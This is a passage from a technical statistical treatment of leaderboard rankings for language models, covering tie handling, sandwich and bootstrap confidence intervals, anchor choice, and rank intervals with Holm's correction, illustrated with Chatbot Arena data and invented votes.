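Under the half-win rule, a vote scores 1, ½ or 0. Let *w* be the probability of a win and *t* the probability of a tie, so that the expected score is *p* = *w* + *t*/2. The expected squared score is *w* + *t*/4, because a tie scores ½ and its square is ¼. This equals *p* − *t*/4, so the variance of a vote is

*p* − *t*/4 − *p*² = *p*(1 − *p*) − *t*/4

Without ties, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*). Ties reduce it because a score of ½ is closer to the average than a win or a loss is.

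In the invented votes, A scored 60% against C, and 60% of their votes were ties. The variance per vote is 0.24 − 0.15 = 0.09, so the standard error over 20 votes is √(0.09/20) = 0.067, compared with 0.110 if there were no ties. A also scored 60% against B, but 10% of those votes were ties, so the standard error falls only from 0.110 to 0.104. With Arena's tie rate of about 23%, a formula that ignores ties makes the interval for two equal systems about 14% too wide.

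Redrawing the votes accounts for ties automatically, since the redraws contain ties at about the same rate as the data. Formulas can give wrong variances, especially if the software accepts only wins and losses. Clayton describes how LMSYS worked around that restriction by duplicating every vote, so that a win became two wins and a tie became one win and one loss. This gives the correct strengths but creates twice as many rows as votes. A standard formula treats every row as independent and gives a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/(2*n*).

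In the invented votes, that formula gives a standard error of 0.077 for A against either opponent. This is too large for C, where the correct value is 0.067, and too small for B, where it is 0.104. The formula is correct only when the tie rate is 2*p*(1 − *p*), as in Edwards's model of two hidden comparisons per vote. For equal systems with a tie rate of 23%, it gives a standard error about 19% too small.

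LMSYS avoided this error in its bootstrap by resampling the original votes before duplicating them. The same error can arise when an AI judge sees each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Wang and colleagues combined the two verdicts into one result before their analysis, since counting both would have doubled the apparent sample size.

### The sandwich variance

A formula can account for ties correctly if it uses the variation in the votes. The standard formula for the error of a Bradley–Terry strength uses only the curvature of the log-likelihood, which measures how sharply it peaks. For two systems with *n* votes, the curvature is *H* = *np*(1 − *p*), and the variance of the lead is 1/*H*. This variance is correct if each vote is an independent win or loss with probability *p*.

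The sandwich variance drops the assumption about how much a vote varies. Each vote contributes *s* − *p*, the difference between its actual and expected scores, to the gradient. The sum of the squared contributions, *M* = Σ(*s* − *p*)², measures their observed scatter, and the variance of the lead is *M*/*H*². With more than two systems, *H* and *M* become matrices, and the formula is *H*⁻¹*MH*⁻¹. The name comes from *M* being between two copies of *H*⁻¹.

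For the 20 votes between A and C alone, *H* = 20 × 0.24 = 4.8 and *M* = 20 × 0.09 = 1.8. The standard error of the lead is √1.8/4.8 = 0.28, or 49 Elo points. The standard formula gives 1/√4.8 = 0.46, or 79 points.

The sandwich can also keep related votes together. Instead of squaring each vote's contribution, one first adds up the contributions from the same prompt and then squares the sum. Applied to all 60 invented votes, the three calculations give these standard errors in Elo points:

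| Lead | Estimate | Standard formula | Sandwich, single votes | Sandwich, whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 59 | 64 | 48 | 41 |
| A over B | 82 | 65 | 58 | 75 |

Resampling whole prompts makes one lead less certain and the other more certain. On six prompts, B beat both A and C. A sample with more prompts like these would lower A and C together, which barely changes the gap between them but greatly changes their gaps to B. The factor 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ likewise falls below 1 when ρ is negative, as it can be for contributions to a difference. Resampling single votes therefore doesn't always give narrower intervals than resampling whole prompts.

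When votes are weighted, the formula multiplies each vote's contribution by its weight before squaring, so a vote with weight 5 adds 25 times as much to *M* as the same vote with weight 1. This accounts for the precision lost when Arena corrects for uneven sampling.

### Chatbot Arena's move from the bootstrap to a formula

In 2024 LMSYS used simulations to compare sandwich intervals with pivot bootstrap intervals. It drew the systems' strengths at random, generated votes from them and checked how often the intervals contained the true strengths. Both methods had good coverage and almost the same average width. In a related simulation, with 20 trials per setting, coverage stayed close to the target however many models there were.

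These simulations tested both methods under favourable conditions, with independent votes that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In the main setting, the strengths came from a distribution between 0 and 1, so no system could lead another by more than 174 Elo points or have more than a 73% chance of winning a vote against it. LMSYS reports similar results for other settings. The simulations don't show how the intervals perform when one user's votes are correlated or the logistic curve is wrong.

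LMSYS also replayed 213,576 real votes, computing bootstrap and sandwich intervals as the sample grew. The sandwich intervals were wider in small samples but more stable, and LMSYS chose them because they were narrower in large samples. Every interval contained the strengths estimated from the full set of votes. This is only weak evidence of good coverage, because the intervals were widened to hold for all models at once and the "true" strengths came from the same votes that the replay used.

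In 2025 LMArena, the company that then ran the site, released *Arena-Rank*, which replaced the bootstrap in the leaderboard's public code with closed-form intervals. These come directly from a formula and need no redraws. This and other improvements made the calculation more than 30 times faster. LMArena's announcement did not name the formula, but the intervals in the published example can be calculated from the variances. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rating of 1124.1 and a variance of 10.85. The square root of 10.85 is 3.29, and 1.96 times that is 6.5, which gives the published interval of 1117.6 to 1130.5.

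Such an interval is always symmetric on the Elo scale, but it works surprisingly well even for a lopsided record. For the 45–5 example, the formula gives 221 to 542, which is closer to the exact 222 to 585 than either bootstrap interval. The formula also gives the same answer every time, while the bootstrap result depends on the random draws.

The bootstrap is still useful when the ranking involves steps that have no simple formula, such as selecting a model version by its results, but every redraw must repeat those steps. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* repeats the selection in every redraw before it calculates the gaps between models.

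### The choice of anchor

A published score is a difference from a reference point, either one system with a fixed score (the anchor) or the average of all the strengths. Its interval therefore includes the uncertainty about that reference. The invented votes give these standard errors, in Elo points with whole prompts as the unit:

| Convention | Score of A | Score of C | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
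| A fixed | 0 | 41 | 75 |
| C fixed | 41 | 0 | 76 |
| B fixed | 75 | 76 | 0 |
| Average fixed | 31 | 32 | 49 |

A's 95% interval is ±147 points if B is the anchor, but ±62 if the average is fixed. A's lead over B has a standard error of 75 in every row. The anchor's standard error is zero because the evaluator fixed its score, not because its quality is known exactly.

The anchor matters most when the systems differ widely in strength. In *Parallel Language Models via Variational Decoding*, Draxler, Geyer and colleagues (2026) had an AI judge compare continuations of 200 prompts by conventional language models and by models that produce several pieces of text at once. They fixed one of their own conventional models at 1000 points because it was in the middle of the group they wanted to compare. They report that this kept the intervals for their models to about ±30–39 points.

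The weakest system in their pool had a score of 58. Its expected score against the anchor, which was fixed at 1000, is less than half a percent, so a vote between them gives about 1/57 as much information about the gap as a vote between equal systems. The intervals for that system and others of its type were about ±45–90, partly because they had played fewer matches. If the weakest system had been the anchor, the current anchor would have had its wide interval instead, because the uncertainty about the gap between them is the same whichever one is fixed. The other models' scores would also have included the uncertainty about the weak system.

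A badly placed anchor thus makes the scores look less certain than the leads between similar systems are. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French public arena, instead fixes the average score. This avoids relying on a single system, but the reference changes when systems enter or leave the pool.

An anchor carried over from an earlier ranking can instead make an interval too narrow. For its smaller comparison, *GraphForge* fixed one model's score at 1362.3, its value in the main ranking. A version of that model with further training scored 1369.5, with an interval of 1319.1 to 1416.5. This interval describes the difference between the two versions. It is too narrow for comparing the new version with the other models in the main ranking because it leaves out the uncertainty in the 1362.3, so the paper labels it "conditional".

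### Errors that redrawing cannot reveal

Bootstrap redraws have the same systematic errors as the original votes. In the evaluation by Draxler and colleagues, the AI judge preferred whichever text it saw first 58.1% of the time. They had the judge compare the texts in both orders in every match so that neither system would benefit. If another evaluation used a judge with the same bias but always showed one system first, that system would lead an equal opponent by 57 Elo points. With enough votes, the interval around 57 would become narrow enough to exclude the correct value of zero.

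Mixing votes from different kinds of judges can cause a similar problem. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) simulated evaluations with some human votes and many AI votes. Fitting all the votes as if they came from the same source gave biased strengths and intervals that contained the true values too rarely. Using only the human votes gave nearly unbiased but less precise estimates. The paper's method uses both but models the AI judge separately. Adding AI votes makes its estimates more precise, but as they accumulate, the number of human votes increasingly limits further gains.

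Some evaluations use predicted preferences in place of votes. *AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for reading visually complex documents, predicts preferences with a regression and ranks models by them. The paper warns that, because its bootstrap keeps these predictions fixed, the intervals omit errors from fitting the regression, repeating the judging and generating new outputs, as well as any systematic bias. If a model gives different answers to the same prompt, resampling its recorded answers cannot fully capture the resulting uncertainty.

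The choice of prompts can matter more than any sampling error. LMSYS had an AI judge compare GPT-4 with Meta's open model Llama 2 on 30 prompts from each of several topics. GPT-4 won 97% of the comparisons on programming games in Python but only 53% on film recommendations, which correspond to Elo leads of 587 and 23 points. LMSYS acknowledges that Arena's mix of prompts, which comes mainly from enthusiasts and researchers, may differ from professional use.

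Bootstrap intervals don't account for the error caused by a wrong model. In Hesterberg's example, a straight line is fitted to data that clearly follow a curve. The bootstrap lines scatter around the original line, with no sign that a line is the wrong shape. The same problem affects Bradley–Terry fits. In the earlier chain, where A and C had each met only B, the fit gave A an 80% chance against C. The usual 95% interval for that chance is 70% to 87%, which looks reasonably precise but assumes that the logistic curve is correct. The sandwich variance doesn't help, because it corrects the width of the interval without changing the prediction.

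## Intervals for ranks, and testing whether two systems differ

People who read a leaderboard usually want to know whether one system is better than another, and intervals around the separate scores can mislead them. In the top-ten table that LMArena published with *Arena-Rank*, which uses votes released in July 2025, a March preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1097.88 and OpenAI's o3 scored 1079.39. The votes favour the preview, but a reader could think the two models are level because their 95% intervals, 1082.00 to 1113.77 and 1072.86 to 1085.92, overlap by about four points.

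### Testing the difference

The right test compares the gap in scores with the standard error of that gap. If the errors in the two scores are independent, their variances add. Here the variances are 65.67 and 11.09, so the standard error of the gap is √76.76 = 8.8 points. The gap of 18.5 points is 2.1 times its standard error, and its 95% interval runs from 1.3 to 35.7, which excludes zero.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is a stricter test than testing the difference directly. Intervals with standard errors *a* and *b* separate only if the gap exceeds 1.96(*a* + *b*), while in the direct test the gap need only exceed 1.96√(*a*² + *b*²). For the gap between the preview and o3, these thresholds are 22.4 and 17.2 points. If *a* and *b* are equal, the intervals separate only when the gap is more than 2.77 times its own standard error, which happens about 0.6% of the time when the two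 systems are equally strong. Intervals that don't overlap are therefore good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals are inconclusive.

The errors in the scores are rarely fully independent, because all the scores come from one fit, with shared opponents and sometimes shared prompts. If two scores have standard errors *a* and *b* and covariance *c*, the variance of their difference is *a*² + *b*² − 2*c*. The covariance is positive if the two scores tend to be too high or too low together.

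In the invented votes, with the average score fixed and whole prompts as the unit, the standard errors for A, C and B were 31, 32 and 49 Elo points. Treating these errors as independent gives A's lead over C a standard error of 45, but the correct value is 41. For A's lead over B, it gives 58 instead of 75, because prompts that raise B's score tend to lower A's. If B is the anchor, the independent formula gives 107 for A's lead over C, because A's and C's scores then both include the error in estimating B.

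Ameli and colleagues give the general rule. If one picks any number *vᵢ* for each system, then adds *vᵢ* + *vⱼ* to the covariance of each pair and 2*vᵢ* to each variance, the variances of all the differences stay the same.

Subtracting one system's strength from the other's in each bootstrap redraw cancels the errors they share, so the interval for the difference needs no covariance formula. For the invented votes, the standard errors give intervals of roughly −21 to 139 points for A's lead over C and −65 to 229 for its lead over B. Both intervals include zero, so twenty prompts are too few to show that A is better than either.

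The *Arena-Rank* table lists variances but no covariances. The missing covariances probably make little difference when comparing the preview with o3, because the interval for their difference would include zero only if the correlation between their errors were below −0.23. For 50 similar systems with a balanced schedule and a fixed average, that correlation would be about −0.02.

A gap of 2.1 standard errors is reasonable evidence that two systems differ if the pair was chosen in advance. But ten systems form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equal, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about two false differences on average. Ranks have the same problem, because a system's rank depends on its comparisons with all the others.

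### Arena's rank spread

In November 2025, LMArena began publishing a rank spread next to each model's position. The calculation uses the separate 95% intervals:

- The best rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lower limit is above this model's upper limit.
- The worst rank is 1 plus the number of other models whose upper limit is above this model's lower limit.

Applied to the ten models in the *Arena-Rank* table, the rule gives these spreads:

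| Model | Score | 95% interval | Rank spread among the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.07 | 1117.61–1130.53 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March preview | 1097.88 | 1082.00–1113.77 | 2–6 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.34 | 1078.44–1108.25 | 2–8 |
| o3 | 1079.39 | 1072.86–1085.92 | 2–9 |
| ChatGPT-4o, March version | 1078.14 | 1071.33–1084.94 | 2–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 1074.80 | 1064.55–1085.05 | 2–10 |
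| DeepSeek R1, May version | 1074.48 | 1067.19–1081.78 | 3–10 |
| Grok 3 preview | 1071.28 | 1063.70–1078.85 | 3–10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, experimental | 1067.21 | 1059.38–1075.04 | 4–10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.26 | 1055.31–1067.22 | 6–10 |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro has a lower limit above 1113.77, so the March preview's best rank is 2. Five other models have an upper limit above 1082.00, so the preview's worst rank is 6.

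Before the change, Arena published only each model's best rank, so five of these models would have shared second place. LMArena acknowledged that the old rule gave high ranks to models with wide intervals, such as new models.

LMArena also calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, but this rule can tie models whose scores clearly differ. The spreads of the March preview (2–6) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (6–10) overlap at sixth place, although the preview leads by 37 points, or 4.2 standard errors.

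The rule's larger weakness is that it ignores the number of models. The gap needed to separate two intervals is 1.96 to 2.77 times its standard error, depending on their widths, whether the leaderboard has ten models or four hundred. With more models, there are more chances for a false separation.

If ten systems are equally strong, they tie for all ten positions, so every rank from 1 to 10 is correct for each of them. If their errors are also independent and their intervals equally wide, a given system's rank spread omits at least one correct rank about 4% of the time. With 45 equal systems, this happens about 12% of the time.

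### Joint confidence sets

LMSYS had described a rule with a firmer guarantee in its 2024 account of the site. The rule starts from a joint confidence set, a region that contains the true scores of all the models at once with 95% probability. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models whose lowest score in the region is above this model's highest. This is the same calculation as Arena's best rank, but with wider intervals.

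If the region contains all the true scores, every model counted as better really is better, so with at least 95% probability no model gets a worse rank than its true rank. Swapping the highest and lowest scores guarantees, in the same way, that no model gets a better rank than its true rank. Separate 95% intervals don't give this guarantee, because with 50 independent intervals there is a 92% chance that at least one misses the true score.

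The guarantee requires wider intervals. LMSYS used an ellipsoid whose size comes from the chi-squared distribution, so each score's interval extends 4.1 standard errors on each side for ten models and 8.1 for fifty, instead of 1.96. If the ten models above were the only ones ranked, the March preview could have any rank from 1 to 10. LMSYS noted that a ranking technically requires this correction but that the correction makes the intervals conservative, and showed the intervals both with and without it.

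Some of the extra width comes from reducing the ellipsoid to a separate interval for each score. Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024), in *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, avoid this step when they combine human and AI votes to rank 12 models by win fraction, counting ties as non-wins. They check whether the ellipsoid contains any point at which two models have equal scores. This check uses the standard error of the gap between the two scores, including their covariance. It is still strict, since with 12 models the gap must exceed 4.6 standard errors. The threshold is this high because the ellipsoid covers every weighted combination of the scores at once, although a ranking needs only the differences between pairs.

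### Why bootstrapped ranks fail

A simpler idea is to rank the systems in every bootstrap redraw and report the middle 95% of each system's ranks. This works when the systems are far apart, but the intervals are too narrow when some systems are equal or nearly equal.

Bootstrap redraws centre on the estimated scores, so they carry over chance differences between systems. Suppose ten equal systems have equally precise scores, spaced as ten random values typically are. The top score is then about three standard errors above the bottom one by chance. The top-scoring system comes last in only about one redraw in 1,000, although it would come last in one in ten fresh samples of votes. Its 95% interval therefore doesn't reach rank 10, which would require it to come last in at least 2.5% of redraws. Only the systems ranked fifth and sixth come both first and last often enough for their intervals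 to span all ten ranks.

More votes don't help, because they shrink the chance gaps between estimated scores and the random variation across bootstrap resamples at the same rate. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved that the bootstrap distribution of ranks generally fails to converge to the correct distribution when systems are equal. The same problem arises when their true scores differ by an amount comparable to the standard error.

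Hall and Miller's remedy is to draw fewer units than the data contain. With a twenty-fifth as many units, the errors in the redraws are five times as large, so the accidental gaps matter much less. Smaller redraws also make real differences harder to see, so the result depends on the size chosen. Hall and Miller suggest a way to choose the size, but also show that the remedy can fail for some near-equal systems.

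Statisticians have also found problems with bootstrapping ranks in other fields. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022) explains that simple bootstrap intervals for journals' ranks are too narrow when the journals' scores are close. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) advises against bootstrapping ranks because differences between institutions tend to be small. The leading models on Arena also have close scores.

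### Building a rank interval from tests

A system's rank is 1 plus the number of better systems, so we can bound it by counting the systems that tests show to be better or worse. *Finite- and Large-Sample Inference for Ranks using Multinomial Data* (Bazylik, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) explains this reasoning in the context of political polls. If tests show that *b* of the *k* systems are better and *w* are worse, the rank lies between 1 + *b* and *k* − *w*, provided none of these findings is false. A system equal in strength to the one being ranked should appear in neither count, so the interval also covers all the positions that equal systems share.

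The remaining task is to limit the chance of even one false finding. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use a correction that the statistician Sture Holm published in 1979. For one system and a 95% interval, the procedure is:

1. Test the system against each of the *k* − 1 others. For each rival, calculate a one-sided p-value for the claim that the rival is better, which is the probability of a gap at least that large in the rival's favour if the two were equal.
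2. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Compare the smallest with 0.025/(*k* − 1), the next with 0.025/(*k* − 2), and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold.
4. Count the rivals that passed before the stop. The best rank is 1 plus that number.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 3 for the claim that the rival is worse. The worst rank is *k* minus the number that passed.

Holm's correction limits the chance of any false finding to 2.5% in each direction, even if the tests are correlated. The interval therefore has at least 95% coverage for that system's rank.

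For the March preview, nine rivals make the first threshold 0.025/9 = 0.0028. Gemini 2.5 Pro is better with a p-value of 0.0014 and passes. No other rival has a higher score, so the best rank is 2. The tests for worse rivals go as follows, treating the errors as independent:

| Rival | Preview's lead | Standard error | p-value | Holm's threshold | Worse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.6 | 8.7 | 0.00001 | 0.0028 | yes |
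| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.7 | 9.0 | 0.0003 | 0.0031 | yes |
| Grok 3 preview | 26.6 | 9.0 | 0.0015 | 0.0036 | yes |
| DeepSeek R1 | 23.4 | 8.9 | 0.0043 | 0.0042 | stop |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, May preview | 23.1 | 9.6 | 0.0084 | – | unresolved |
| ChatGPT-4o | 19.7 | 8.8 | 0.013 | – | unresolved |
| o3 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 0.017 | – | unresolved |
| Grok 4 | 4.5 | 11.1 | 0.34 | – | unresolved |

Three rivals are worse, so the worst rank is 10 − 3 = 7 and the interval is 2–7. Without the correction, every rival in the table except Grok 4 would pass at 0.025, and the interval would be 2–3. The preview's lead over o3, for example, is significant on its own but not after correcting for nine comparisons.

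Arena's rule gave a similar interval, 2–6. The two methods agree on seven of the ten models. The test-based interval is wider for the March preview and DeepSeek R1, and narrower for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The methods agree so well partly because there are only ten models. With nine rivals, Holm's first threshold is a gap of 2.77 standard errors, the same gap at which two equally wide intervals just separate. With 44 rivals, Holm's first threshold rises to about 3.25, while Arena's rule stays the same.

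Neuhof and Benjamini made this comparison for 45 models in the same release of Arena votes, keeping only models with more than 2,000 comparisons. Their intervals matched Arena's rank spreads for 23 models, including the top ten, and were wider for 21 and narrower for one. For Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, Arena's spread was 27–32 and their interval was 25–35. Arena's rule therefore made many positions below the top ten look more certain than the tests could justify.

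The two researchers also compared test-based intervals with bootstrapped ranks in simulations. They generated scores for 10 or 30 systems, with 10 or 200 observations per system, and in some runs made some systems exactly equal.

| Method | Coverage, no equal systems | Coverage, some equal systems |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped ranks | 0.984 | 0.661 |
| Pairwise tests with Holm's correction | 0.999 | 0.984 |

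When the systems were equal, the bootstrap intervals missed about a third of the time. The test-based intervals were reliable in both cases, but their coverage was well above 95%, so they were wider than necessary. The simulated data were numerical scores, not votes, but the bootstrap should fail in the same way with votes because redraws of votes also centre on the estimates.

The tests need reliable p-values, which are harder to get from small samples. Using a survey of Australian voters, Bazylik and colleagues compared exact tests, which are valid for any sample size, with bootstrapped differences. In Greater Melbourne, the exact tests gave the Greens a rank interval containing only fourth place, while the bootstrap intervals ran from third to seventh. In their simulations, one version of the bootstrap had too little coverage in small samples. Neither approach always gave the shorter interval.

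### One system or all of them

The interval of 2–7 has 95% coverage for the March preview considered alone. This is called marginal coverage, and it suits a developer who wants to know where one system ranks. If ten systems each have such an interval, the chance that all ten intervals contain the true ranks can be as low as 50%.

Someone who picks a system after looking through the whole table needs simultaneous coverage, meaning a 95% probability that every interval contains its system's true rank. Neuhof and Benjamini point out that such intervals remain valid whichever systems the reader selects. Applying a single Holm procedure at the 5% level to all *k*(*k* − 1) one-sided tests produces these intervals.

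Comparing ten systems takes 90 tests, so the first threshold is 0.05/90 = 0.00056. The March preview's interval widens to 1–8 because the tests no longer show that it is worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro or better than Grok 3. This interval is narrower than the 1–10 from the joint chi-squared region, with the same guarantee for all ten ranks. The March preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the only models that could still be first.

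Holm's correction is often stricter than necessary, because tests that share a system are correlated. Bootstrapping the differences instead of the ranks can give better thresholds. In each redraw, one divides the error in every difference by its standard error and records the largest result. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces 1.96 in all the intervals. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) builds its intervals from such maxima, and treats the order of two models as "statistically resolved" only if the interval for their difference excludes zero. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) also bootstraps score differences to get intervals for ranks, and adds noise to protect the voters' privacy.

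### Differences too small to matter

With enough votes, a test can detect differences too small for anyone to notice. Two systems seven Elo points apart split their votes about 51–49. If there were no ties, about 9,400 votes between them would reduce the margin of error to seven points, and more votes would eventually separate them in the ranking.

An evaluator can instead set a margin δ and test whether the lead is greater than δ. The test subtracts δ from the lead before dividing by the standard error. With a margin of 10 points, the March preview's lead over o3 falls from 2.1 standard errors to 1.0, so even a single test would not show that the lead exceeds the margin. Neuhof and Benjamini recommend choosing the margin in advance from knowledge of the application, or estimating it from a separate part of the data. Otherwise an evaluator could choose whichever margin gives the ranking they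 prefer.

We can conclude that two systems are practically equal only if the whole interval for their difference lies between −δ and δ. Failing to show that a lead exceeds the margin is not enough. The interval for the difference between the preview and o3 was 1.3 to 35.7, so their gap could be trivial or substantial.

### Questions, subjects or prompt wordings

Every test needs a unit of observation, just as the bootstrap needs a resampling unit. In a workshop paper of July 2026, Neuhof and Benjamini examined the choice of unit on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They had 15 models' answers to 100 questions per subject, each asked in 100 wordings.

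Grouping these answers differently changes the standard error of the gap in average accuracy between two models, but not the gap itself. The differences between models were clear in the tests when each of the 570,000 answers per model was a separate unit, and the result was similar when the units were the 100 wordings. When the units were the 57 subjects, many rank intervals overlapped, and three models could each have ranked fourth.

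The models were harder to distinguish across subjects than across wordings, mainly because their relative performance varied more between subjects. The smaller number of subjects mattered less, since the models remained distinguishable when the researchers repeated the analysis with only 57 wordings. Within a single subject, with 100 questions and 100 wordings, relative performance varied more between questions than between wordings. The models fell into several groups on clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were indistinguishable on virology.

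As with the bootstrap, the unit treated as independent determines whether the result applies to new wordings of the same questions or to new subjects of the same kind. Treating every answer as independent supports a ranking only on the existing benchmark. Some of that ranking's precision also had little practical value, because with a margin of two percentage points the rank intervals overlapped for all three units.

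Even a precisely known average rank may be a poor predictor of a model's rank on a new task. Neuhof and Benjamini therefore construct prediction intervals meant to contain a model's rank on a new task of the same kind. They compute a rank interval for each existing task, sort the lower and upper limits separately, and discard a chosen share of the lowest lower limits and the highest upper limits. On TabArena, which tests 44 machine-learning models on 51 data sets, they used the 13th-lowest lower limit and the 39th-lowest upper limit. This guarantees only a 45% chance that the interval contains the model's rank on a new data set, though coverage in their simulations was usually far higher.

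Collecting more data on each task makes that task's rank interval narrower, but a model that is first on some tasks and tenth on others will still have a wide prediction interval. Two of TabArena's top models, CatBoost and RealMLP, had the same prediction interval for different reasons. CatBoost's rank was uncertain on most data sets, while RealMLP's was precise on some and very uncertain on others. The researchers did not calculate prediction intervals across Arena's prompt categories, because a prompt can belong to several categories.

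## What recorded votes show about ties and fragile rankings

The half-win rule and the standard tie models all treat a tie as a sign that two systems are close in strength. We can test that assumption on recorded votes, which also show how few votes can separate first place from second.

### How tie models fit Arena's votes

Ameli and colleagues fitted 30 models to 1,374,996 Arena comparisons of 129 chatbots, of which 20.4% were ties. Six were versions of Bradley–Terry with no probability for a tie. The other 24 were versions of Davidson's model and of Rao and Kupper's, with between one and 2,580 tie parameters.

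The versions with a single tie parameter fitted badly. Their errors on ties exceeded 10%, and Ameli and colleagues' conference slides give a range of 10% to 20%. These versions predict the same tie rate for any two pairs with the same gap in strength.

The obvious remedy is a separate tie parameter for each pair, but 129 chatbots form 8,256 possible pairs, and many of those have few votes or none. Ameli and colleagues instead built each pair's parameter from numbers that belong to the two systems. In the simplest version, the parameter for systems *i* and *j* is

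η*ᵢⱼ* = *gᵢ*φ*ⱼ* + *gⱼ*φ*ᵢ*

Here *gᵢ* is a fitted number for system *i*, and the φ values are fixed weights. A larger η*ᵢⱼ* makes ties between systems *i* and *j* more common. This version has 129 tie parameters, one for each chatbot, and the larger versions sum ten or twenty terms of the same form. The change cut the errors on ties about a hundredfold and improved the fit to wins and losses by a comparable amount.

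Some of that improvement was inevitable, because extra parameters always bring a model closer to the data it is fitted to. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary. They follow a cosine curve along the numbered list of chatbots, so numbering the chatbots differently would change the fit. But with over a million votes, the one-parameter models' misfit of 10% or more is unlikely to be due to chance.

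A better tie model can reduce the influence of ties on the estimated strengths. In Davidson's model, the chance that *i* wins a vote that isn't a tie is π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*), whatever the tie parameter is. If every pair has its own tie parameter, the model can match each pair's tie rate exactly for any strengths, so the ties carry no information about the strengths and the estimates are the same as if the ties were dropped.

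Davidson's model could not match the tie counts in the invented votes with one shared parameter. A separate tie parameter for each system is enough to match them all, because three systems form only three pairs. A's lead over C then rises from 81 Elo points to 106, and its lead over B stays at 113, the same leads as in the fit without ties.

### How little the ranking moved

Although the 30 models differed in fit, they ranked the chatbots in much the same way. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, ranges from about 0.96 to 1 in the slides' comparison of the rankings. At 0.96, two rankings disagree on 2% of pairs of chatbots, or about 165 of the 8,256. The top positions were similar across models, and most of the differences were lower down.

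Some of the 30 models also let a system's perceived quality vary from vote to vote, and a few let these variations be correlated between systems. This feature accounted for more of the disagreement between rankings than the tie treatment did. When Ameli and colleagues grouped the rankings by similarity, they found two clusters, one for models with the feature and one for models without it.

This agrees with Arena's tables, where the leader stayed first with or without ties while the range of scores widened by more than 100 points. In both cases, the treatment of ties changed the distances between systems much more than their order. The half-win rule is therefore good enough for a plain ranking, but predicting how often two given systems will tie requires more than one tie parameter.

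### Easy prompts and ties

If closeness in strength doesn't explain most ties, the prompts might. Two competent systems asked for the capital of France will both answer correctly, so a judge has little reason to prefer either, even if one is much better at harder tasks.

A second team tested this idea in October 2025 on three sets of arena votes in which 30% to 40% of the results were ties. They ran four rating systems through each set vote by vote, predicting each result from the current ratings before updating them. In one version, they updated the ratings after every vote. In the other, they skipped the update after ties but still counted ties when scoring the predictions.

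Skipping the updates for ties improved accuracy by 1% to 3% in relative terms for all four rating systems. For Bradley–Terry, the gain was 1.1%, which would raise an accuracy of 50% to 50.55%, or one more correct prediction in about 180 votes. Skipping randomly chosen votes instead did not produce the same benefit, so the gain did not come simply from making fewer updates.

The gain from discarding ties is too small to change anyone's choice of system. But ties made up at least 30% of the votes, so discarding them should have made the predictions worse if they had contained useful evidence about strength.

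The team then had an AI model rate the prompts for difficulty and for how objective their expected answers were. Prompts rated very easy ended in ties 1.37 times as often as other prompts, and highly objective prompts 1.35 times as often. If the other prompts tied 35% of the time, these ratios would give tie rates of about 48% and 47%. The two groups probably overlap, since a simple factual question is both easy and objective, so multiplying the ratios would be wrong.

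Prompt difficulty affects scores when ties count as half-wins, because a larger share of ties moves the expected score closer to 50%. Suppose one system wins two thirds of its decisive votes against another, on easy and hard prompts alike. If 60% of the votes on easy prompts are ties, its expected score there is 57%, a lead of 47 Elo points. If only 10% of the votes on hard prompts are ties, its expected score there is 65%, a lead of 108 points. Without ties, the lead would be 120 points on both. Leads on a leaderboard that counts ties as half-wins can therefore shrink just because visitors start asking easier questions.

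The smaller lead is accurate for someone who mostly asks easy questions, since they would gain little from the better system, but it would mislead someone choosing a system for difficult work.

### Whether the gap in ratings predicts ties

The October study also compared tie rates with the gap between the two systems' ratings and found almost no relationship. This seems to contradict the standard tie models, which make ties most common between equal systems. But those models predict only a weak relationship over the gaps that matter on most leaderboards. The table gives their predictions if equal systems tie 35% of the time:

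| Gap in strength, Elo scale | Tie rate, Davidson | Tie rate, Rao–Kupper |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% |
| 100 | 34% | 33% |
| 200 | 32% | 26% |
| 400 | 24% | 13% |

If most votes were between systems less than 100 points apart, the tie rate would decline only slightly under either model. A flat tie rate would be strong evidence against Rao and Kupper's model only if the data included many votes between systems at least 200 points apart. Even votes across a 200-point gap would provide little evidence against Davidson's model.

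The vote-by-vote ratings weaken the test further because they are noisy measures of strength, and that noise makes any real relationship look flatter. If the true gaps between the compared systems had a standard deviation of 100 points, the long-run noise in Elo ratings at *K* = 32 would reduce the fitted slope of a straight-line relationship by about a third.

The main result, a 1.1% gain for Bradley–Terry, also came from ratings updated after each vote, so it may not carry over to a batch fit. A more convincing test would fit strengths to half of the votes in one batch, then compare tie rates in the other half with the gaps between the fitted strengths.

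Another weakness is that one AI model labelled which prompts were easy, and its labels may not match what the voters found easy. Random labelling mistakes would hide part of a real effect, so the true ratios could be larger than 1.37 and 1.35. Systematic mistakes could push the ratios either way, for instance if the model tended to label short prompts as easy and short prompts led to ties for some other reason.

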